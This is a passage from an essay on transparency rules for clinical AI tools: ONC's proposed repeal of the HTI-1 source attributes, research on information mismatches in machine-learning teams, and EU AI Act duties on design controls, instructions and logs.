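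ONC justifies the proposal by citing cost and doubts about the benefit. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* describes the criteria it wanted to remove or revise as well established in the market, duplicating other rules, or getting in the way of innovation. For the attributes, ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. The health department expects the whole rule to save more than $1.5 billion, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026), so the figure is little help in estimating what the attributes cost.

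The American Hospital Association supported the general aim of cutting duplicate criteria but asked ONC to leave this requirement as it was. A letter from the California Attorney General (2026) compared the attributes to a nutrition label. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, called them "one of the most significant guardrails currently in place on a federal level" in a news release quoted by HealthLeaders.

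I find neither side's evidence strong.

The disclosure requirement took effect at the start of 2025, according to Healthcare Dive, and ONC proposed repealing it less than a year later. Few disclosures can be shown to have helped patients in that time, whether or not the requirement was working. The hospitals' support suggests that some buyers valued the information, though they did not pay directly to produce it.

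Developers still have some duties. The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* advises developers of predictive tools to check their customer contracts, the Food and Drug Administration's requirements where these apply, and anti-discrimination laws. A hospital can still require a developer to provide the same 31 facts before it buys a tool. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and is also less likely to have staff who could test the tool themselves.

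### Are such documents complete, and does anyone read them?

A developer who sets out to comply may still leave things out. Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues compared existing documentation templates with the AI Act for Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, in *TechOps*

One paper that introduces a set of open-source templates found that existing templates do not cover a system's whole life while also meeting the Act's requirements. The finding is about the templates rather than what developers write in them, but developers tend to leave out a fact when the template has no heading for it.

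It is harder to establish whether people read the disclosures. A hospital with 50 predictive tools would have 1,550 attributes to read under HTI-1, and a nurse who receives an alert at three in the morning will not open any of them. A purchasing committee might well read all 31 for a tool it is about to buy. Record software could count how often staff open the page of attributes, which would have been a fairly easy way to test ONC's doubt about their usefulness. Staff who read the attributes may still misunderstand them, as the confusion among British police officers about what a face match proves suggests.

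### Information that teams do not pass on

Information about a system's limits also gets lost before any document reaches a customer. In *Characterizing and Detecting Mismatch in Machine-Learning-Enabled Systems* (2021), Lewis, Bellomo and Ozkaya of the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, interviewed and surveyed practitioners who build and run machine-learning systems. Usually, data scientists train the model, software engineers build it into a product, and operations staff keep the product running. The researchers define a mismatch as a problem caused by one group's wrong assumption about part of the system, which another group could have corrected by sharing what it knew.

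Many of the mismatches concerned the trained model itself, for example when engineers received it without a proper specification or the data to test it. Others concerned the data the model would receive in use and the computers it would run on. The groups also disagreed about which information mattered most, and this helps explain why it wasn't shared. For example, a data scientist may think it's obvious that a model works only on daytime pictures and not mention it to an engineer who doesn't know.

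The researchers wanted to replace some of the prose with machine-readable descriptors, which are files that record the attributes of each part of a system in a fixed form. They were collecting the attributes from writing by academics and practitioners, and planned to express each mismatch as a formula that a program can test. One sample formula has the form A1 + A2 > A4. If A1 is the memory a model needs, A2 the memory other software uses and A4 the memory the computer has, the formula is true when the model won't fit in memory.

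Another sample formula uses a chi-square test, which measures whether two sets of counts differ by more than chance would explain. Imagine that 60% of the patients in a tool's training data were under 65, and that a hospital's first 1,000 patients divide equally into 500 younger and 500 older ones. The training data would lead one to expect 600 and 400, so the test gives

(500 − 600)² ÷ 600 + (500 − 400)² ÷ 400 ≈ 42

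With two groups, chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only one time in twenty, so the program would report a mismatch above that threshold. But among 100,000 patients, a share of 60.5% instead of 60% gives a value above 10, even though a difference that small would hardly matter to a doctor. A useful descriptor would also state how large a difference the tool can tolerate, which someone has to determine by testing.

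In 2021, the mapping from attributes to formulas was still a plan, and neither law adopted it. Article 13 of the EU AI Act allows instructions in "an appropriate digital format or otherwise", so a scanned leaflet could qualify.

### Is a written limit enough?

Listing a limit for users can be much less effective than having the system enforce it. Suppose a developer tested a prediction tool only on adults, and doctors use it for about 300 children a month. If 90% of the doctors know the limit and remember it nine times out of ten, about 57 children a month still get an untested prediction. A program that checked the date of birth and declined to make predictions for children would prevent nearly all of these cases without relying on the doctors' memory.

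Software can't enforce every limit. For example, IDx-DR isn't meant for patients already diagnosed with retinopathy, but that diagnosis may be in another clinic's files. Other limits describe average performance, such as a model's low accuracy before a doctor has ordered any tests, and can't be checked for a single patient. In these cases a written statement is the only protection. It is most useful to the people who decide whether to buy the tool, because they make one decision and have time to read it.

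Outsiders cannot judge a limit that is enforced but not disclosed. The match threshold for the British police database, for example, is secret.

The AI Act requires more than disclosure. Providers must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible, then add controls for the risks they cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. If these requirements had applied to Tesla's Autopilot, a sentence in the manual about suitable roads would have been a poor way to meet them. For remote face identification, the Act also requires two qualified people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, though national or EU law can waive this for the police where it would be disproportionate.

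Deployers must use a high-risk system according to its instructions and suspend its use if they have reason to think that it presents a risk even when they follow them. This gives a written limit more force than a warning in a car manual, but it also gives providers a reason to write long lists of limits, so that the blame falls on whoever crosses one. The Act counters this to some extent by making providers evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a hospital ignoring a limit on page 40 of the instructions.

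High-risk systems must also keep automatic logs, and deployers must store the logs they control for at least six months. If each entry recorded whether the input was inside the stated limits, an inspector could count how often staff had used the system outside them. Article 12 requires logs that help to identify risky situations, but it does not list use outside the stated limits as one of them.
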